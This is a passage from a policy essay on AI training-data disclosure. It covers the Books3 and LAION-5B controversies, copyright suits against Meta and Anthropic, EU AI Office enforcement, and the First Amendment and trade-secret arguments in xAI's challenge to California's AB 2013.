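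In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its first LLaMA model that listed Books3 in a table of training data. That July the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta. They could follow public documents from Meta's table to the Pile, then to Books3 and then to a pirate library, so they didn't need to test the model for traces of their work. In August a Danish anti-piracy group, the Rights Alliance, had the Books3 file removed from the website that hosted it. In September *The Atlantic* put a search tool online so that authors could look themselves up.

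The disclosure enabled the authors to sue Meta, but in June 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. The judge stressed that the ruling covered only the 13 authors in the case.

A second group of writers did better against Anthropic. They sued in August 2024, partly because Anthropic had acknowledged using the Pile. Evidence from the lawsuit showed that the company had also downloaded more than seven million books from other pirate libraries, which it had never announced. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The judge had excluded Books3 from the works covered by the class action, so the payment was for copies that the writers discovered only because a court could compel Anthropic to produce its records.

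The lawsuits help explain why developers prefer to describe their training data in general terms. Meta published its Llama 2 paper eleven days after Silverman and others sued, and this time it described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, because Meta must have written most of the paper earlier. OpenAI had also stopped giving details in March 2023, when it withheld information about GPT-4's data, citing competition and safety.

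The AI Accountability Lab noted in August that developers rarely explain in their training data summaries what they do when a public dataset is forced offline, as Books3 was. Models trained on Books3 before its removal had already learned from the books.

Researchers found a more serious problem in LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images, released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION. Stability AI used parts of the list to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. His team had checked entries against databases of digital fingerprints of known illegal images, so nobody had to look at the pictures. They identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

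LAION took the dataset offline almost immediately. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links using lists from child protection organisations. Disclosure worked here as its supporters hope, because an outsider found the fault and the owner corrected it. The correction did not change copies that developers had already made of the old version, or models they had already trained on it.

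The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million of those on LAION's list. Another developer that collected billions of images from the web might well have gathered some of the same files, but if it kept its list private, nobody outside the company could have found them. LAION drew public criticism because it had published its list. Its case gives other developers as much reason to keep their data private as to filter them carefully.

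### The AI Office's inquiry

In Europe, promises had little effect before the AI Office could impose fines. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which committed them to publishing a summary of their training data, as Open Future pointed out in December 2025. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

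The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. It asked makers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these companies had either not published the training-data form or not replied to informal copyright questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

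Companies must answer the European Commission's requests. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine the company for not answering, before it has decided anything about the company's training data summary. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself.

The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission hasn't named the recipients, although Virkkunen said they were spread across the world. An author therefore can't find out whether a particular developer is under pressure. In December the AI Accountability Lab still described the AI Office as investigating, and fines as a risk for companies that don't comply.

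The lab's two counts give a rough idea of what changed in the meantime.

| | 7 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries found | 39 | 80 |
| Models that seemed to need a summary and had none | 20 | 46 |
| Share of these models with a summary | 66% | 63% |
| Chinese developers with at least one summary | 1 | 4 |

The number of summaries doubled, but the number of missing summaries more than doubled, so the share of models with a summary hardly changed. This is partly because developers kept releasing models. The lab also said in August that it would start separately counting closely related models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, which lengthens the list of missing summaries even if no developer's disclosure has become worse.

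The clearest improvement is among Chinese companies. In August the lab could find a summary only from MiniMax, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published them. The timing fits the AI Office's requests, though the companies may have been preparing summaries anyway. Quality improved less, and most December transparency grades were still a C or C+. The threat of a fine seems to have had more effect on whether developers published a summary than on how detailed it was.

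Outsiders may find it hard to push the AI Office further. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes three channels for reporting to the office. Anyone can use the first, but it covers AI systems that the office supervises, while the duty to publish a summary applies to the underlying model. The second is for people who work with AI developers, and the third is for companies that build products on another developer's model, such as the law-software firm that fine-tunes one. A novelist complaining about a missing summary doesn't clearly fit any of these channels, but could still write to the office.

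The EU may also change what developers owe to authors. In its reply to a European Parliament resolution on copyright and AI, the European Commission (2026) wrote that the summary and the separate duty to have a copyright policy "should support compliance with EU copyright law", but it is reviewing whether they are enough. A consultation that opened in May asked whether rights holders have adequate access to information about training data, and could lead to a proposal for new legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

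### Enforcement in California

California has prepared to enforce AB 2013, but there is little sign that it has begun. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Justice requested money from a fund connected with the Unfair Competition Law to monitor and enforce AB 2013. The article, dated 30 November, describes enforcement action as possible against a developer whose training data summary is missing or inadequate, but mentions no case of it.

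The state's lawyers have instead been defending the law against xAI, which asked a federal appeals court on 18 November to stop California from enforcing it against the company. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. A lower court had refused the same request in March, so the duty to publish stayed in effect and the state could still enforce it.

Enforcement would take a lot of work in any case. Developers post their documents on their own websites and don't have to send the state a copy, so officials would have to look for each one. If a developer had published nothing, the state would have a fairly simple case, provided the law covered the developer's system. A short document that touches on every topic, such as OpenAI's 250-word document, would be harder to challenge, because the state would have to persuade a court that a "high-level summary" needs more detail than that.

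California's illustrators and novelists can use the documents as leads. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of their drawings. A summary might name a source to search and the period when the developer collected the data. If it names only "publicly available" data, the illustrator has nothing to search and would have to sue to find out more, as the authors in the Anthropic case did.

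## Trade secrets and free speech as limits on disclosure

How much detail California can demand depends partly on *xAI v. Bonta*, a lawsuit against the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, argues that AB 2013 violates the US Constitution. According to CAIDP, which supports the law, the case is one of the first major federal tests of whether a state can make AI companies describe their training data.

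### The case so far

xAI filed its complaint on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a short disclosure that, by its own account, gave away no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had the right to sue because it had disclosed only part of what the law might require and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But xAI also had to show that it would probably win the case, and Bernal found that it had not done so on any of its three claims.

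xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the court that ordered an end to QR-code-only labels for bioengineered food. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends, Popular AI reports. The ruling, still pending on 28 November, will decide whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the main case is on hold until then.

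### Compelled speech

xAI sets out its free speech argument in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent, even about facts. AB 2013 dictates which facts a developer must publish, so it regulates speech by its content, and courts apply their strictest test to such laws. xAI says the law would fail any demanding test, because consumers care how well a model performs and a list of data sources can't tell them. It already publishes test results.

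xAI also accuses California of favouring some viewpoints, since the law exempts security, aviation and military systems and its supporters wanted to expose biased data. Bernal was not persuaded. The passage about bias that xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and Bernal found nothing in the statute that tries to change what models say.

California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which help people compare AI systems. Bernal largely accepted this argument and treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political or artistic speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. In one of Bernal's examples, a consumer wants to know, before relying on a model, whether its developer used certain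 medical data. The judge thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use such information.

But Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim in the end, because a trial might show that high-level summaries do little for consumers. Few studies have looked at what people do with information about training data, which would help xAI. The consumer in Bernal's example would learn nothing about medical data from a summary that lists only "publicly available" sources.

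xAI's alternative, relying on test results, has its own weakness. CAIDP and a group of AI researchers told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means that test questions were in the training data, so a model may score well because it has seen the answers. A consumer who trusts test scores therefore has a reason to ask about the data, although a high-level summary would rarely settle the question.

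### Three levels of scrutiny

American courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that affect speech. The stricter the level, the more the government has to prove.

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | The law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary | Judge Bernal |
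| The *Zauderer* test | The required facts are uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome to publish | California and its supporters |

The court's choice of standard may decide the case. Under strict scrutiny, xAI could win by pointing to a less intrusive way to inform consumers, such as published test results. Under intermediate scrutiny, the outcome would depend on evidence of how useful the summaries are. Under *Zauderer*, California would need to show only a reasonable link between the summaries and a real public interest.

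The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Court held that the state could require the lawyer to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. Bernal declined to use the test because the Supreme Court has seldom applied it outside misleading advertising.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a friend-of-the-court brief filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, argues that Bernal should have used *Zauderer*. It points out that the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* in 2019 to a Berkeley rule that made shops tell customers about mobile phone radiation, although nobody had been misled. This is a strong argument because appeal panels normally have to follow their court's earlier rulings. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech,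 also supports California. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to accurate information about products because such information helps people make informed choices.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI would also endanger laws in California, Illinois and New York that make developers publish safety information, and perhaps disclosure laws in other industries. The people it quotes think xAI will probably lose, but they work for groups that back California.

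### What courts have decided about product labels

xAI's best food precedent is about milk. Vermont required labels on dairy products from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, although the FDA had found no significant difference between their milk and other milk. The state did not claim that the hormone endangered health. In 1996 a federal appeals court blocked the law in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy*. It held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify forcing a company to make even an accurate statement.

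xAI now uses the same phrase against California. It told the Ninth Circuit that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest the state had offered in the lower court, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). But the court that decided the milk case narrowed its own ruling five years later, when it upheld Vermont's labels for lamps containing mercury. It said the milk ruling applied only where a state had no interest beyond satisfying curiosity.

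California can draw on *American Meat Institute v. USDA*, a 2014 case about labels naming the countries where an animal was raised and slaughtered. Meat companies argued that *Zauderer* applied only to disclosures meant to prevent deception. The full D.C. Circuit disagreed and upheld the labels, citing their long history, shoppers' interest in them and their value during an outbreak of food poisoning. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork in 2015, after Canada and Mexico won a trade dispute over it.

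Training data disclosure seems closer to the meat labels than to the milk labels. People may have reasons beyond curiosity to want to know whether a developer used their personal details, copied their books or trained on a dataset known to contain child abuse images. But they can learn little of this from a summary that names no dataset, which makes it harder for California to show that the law serves those interests.

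AB 2013 also burdens xAI less than the law in another food case burdened advertisers. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, because each warning had to fill 20% of the advertisement. AB 2013 requires a page on the developer's website, in the developer's own words, and does not regulate its advertising.

In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked parts of California's climate disclosure laws, which business groups had challenged on free speech grounds. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but blocked the rules on indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers, and on the financial risks of climate change. The lower court's *Order Denying Plaintiffs'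 Motion for Preliminary Injunction* had left all these requirements in place.

The outcome fits a distinction between facts a company can measure itself and estimates about other companies or the future, although the judges may have had other reasons. Most of AB 2013's 12 topics look safe by that distinction, because a developer knows when it collected its data and whether it paid for them. The requirement to explain how the datasets further the system's purpose is closer to a judgement. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may have to describe data it has never seen, which puts it in a similar position to a company reporting its suppliers' emissions.

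### Vagueness

The Constitution requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands, and courts are stricter about this when the law affects speech. xAI argues that AB 2013 fails this test because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". A "high-level summary" could be 100 words or 100 pages, and the 12 topics are only a minimum, so a developer can't know what else to include. xAI fears that developers will publish more than they need to, just to be safe.

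California told the court that the statute gives enough guidance, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). Judge Bernal agreed for now, calling the 12 topics a "precise list" and noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. Bernal left open whether the law covers only data used to train a model or all data used to develop it.

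xAI's vagueness claim is probably its weakest, though the law is ambiguous. OpenAI's short document and Anthropic's more detailed one show how differently developers can read the same list of 12 topics. But a law can be unclear in some cases without being unconstitutional, and a developer that addresses all 12 topics in good faith has little reason to expect a penalty for being brief.

### The taking of trade secrets

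The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without fair payment, and since 1984 the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for a limited time. Publishing this information would destroy its secrecy, and California offers no payment for that loss.

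xAI illustrates the value of sources with legal data. Many developers use the websites of courts, but one that also uses a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, may train a better model. In its reply to California on appeal, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what to collect.

California responds that the law requires only a high-level description and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish. Judge Bernal agreed that xAI had offered "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI had acknowledged that developers' datasets overlap, and it never said that its own were unique or unusually large. It could submit more specific evidence without exposing its secrets, since courts accept confidential evidence under seal.

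In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that a summary would reveal much. A developer with a clever filtering method can say that it filters its data without describing the method. Hattingh knows of no successful claim that a disclosure law seized a trade secret outright. As a more conventional fallback, xAI asks the court to weigh the economic damage, the purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

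xAI supports that argument with *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 ruling against a Massachusetts law that required cigarette companies to report each brand's added ingredients, ranked by amount, and allowed the state to publish them. A federal appeals court held that this would take the companies' trade secrets without payment. Food companies print ranked ingredient lists on every package, but American law has required this for decades, so no company starts selling a food expecting to hide its main ingredients. Hattingh similarly argues that states should set AI disclosure rules while the industry is young, before companies can reasonably rely on secrecy.

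The timing of the law helps xAI with its older models. xAI began work in early 2023, and a California legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, two months after xAI released the first version of Grok. Grok 3 and Grok 4 came out in 2025, after the governor signed the law. xAI could therefore have weighed the disclosure rules before releasing them, even if it had already collected some of the data.

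California's two defences are also in tension. To defeat the trade secret claim, it stresses how little the law requires, but to justify the law under the First Amendment, it has to show that the summaries are useful. xAI has a milder version of the same problem, because it says the information is worthless to consumers but valuable to competitors. Those claims could both be true, since competitors have the expertise and money to use the information.

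### Public evidence and a private recipe

Food law handles this conflict by requiring a GRAS conclusion to rest on public evidence, while letting the company keep secret how much of the ingredient it uses in a product such as a snack bar. The company can also keep secret any production details that the safety case doesn't depend on. US pesticide law makes a similar distinction.

| Rule | What is public | What can stay secret | Who can see the secret part |
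|---|---|---|---|
| GRAS conclusion | The evidence needed to show safety | The food's recipe and inessential production details | The FDA, if it asks |
| US pesticide law | Health and safety studies | Manufacturing methods and the names of some inactive ingredients | The Environmental Protection Agency |
| EU training-data summary | Large public datasets and the most-crawled domains | Licensing partners and most private datasets | The AI Office, if it asks |
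| AB 2013 | A high-level summary of 12 topics | Any further detail | No agency named |

xAI relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court ruling on the pesticide law. Monsanto had objected to the government's plan to publish its safety studies. The Court held that publication could be a taking only for studies submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law had promised confidentiality. A company that submitted studies later knew the terms and could decide whether selling the pesticide was worth it. An AI disclosure law would therefore be easier to defend against a takings claim if it applied only to future models and said exactly what would become public.

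For training data, the private recipe could be how much of each source a developer used and how it selected the material. The public evidence would be whatever supports the developer's claims about the data. For example, if a developer said it had removed child abuse images, an outside auditor could run the kind of fingerprint check that found suspected images through LAION's list, then publish the method and the number of matches without revealing anything about the sources to competitors.

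The same approach could help authors. A developer could answer "yes" or "no" when a website's owner asked whether the site was in the developer's training data. The developer could require proof of ownership so that a competitor couldn't reconstruct the full list of sites by asking about millions of them. An auditor could check a sample of the answers.

The split works less well for a model's behavior. xAI's preference for publishing test results resembles the GRAS rule, since both rely on evidence about the product, not its recipe. But toxicologists know what substance they are testing, while testers who haven't seen a model's training data may not know what to ask, as with the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. Experts also don't agree on which tests would show that a model is safe, and GRAS status requires that kind of agreement for an ingredient.

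Hattingh suggests that showing some information to regulators instead of the public could meet part of the need for disclosure. Courts already allow similar limited access. xAI cites an order protecting OpenAI's training data in a copyright case as proof that such data deserve secrecy, but the order also set the terms on which the plaintiffs' side could inspect the data. Limited access helps only if someone uses it, and the FDA has rarely asked to see companies' GRAS files.
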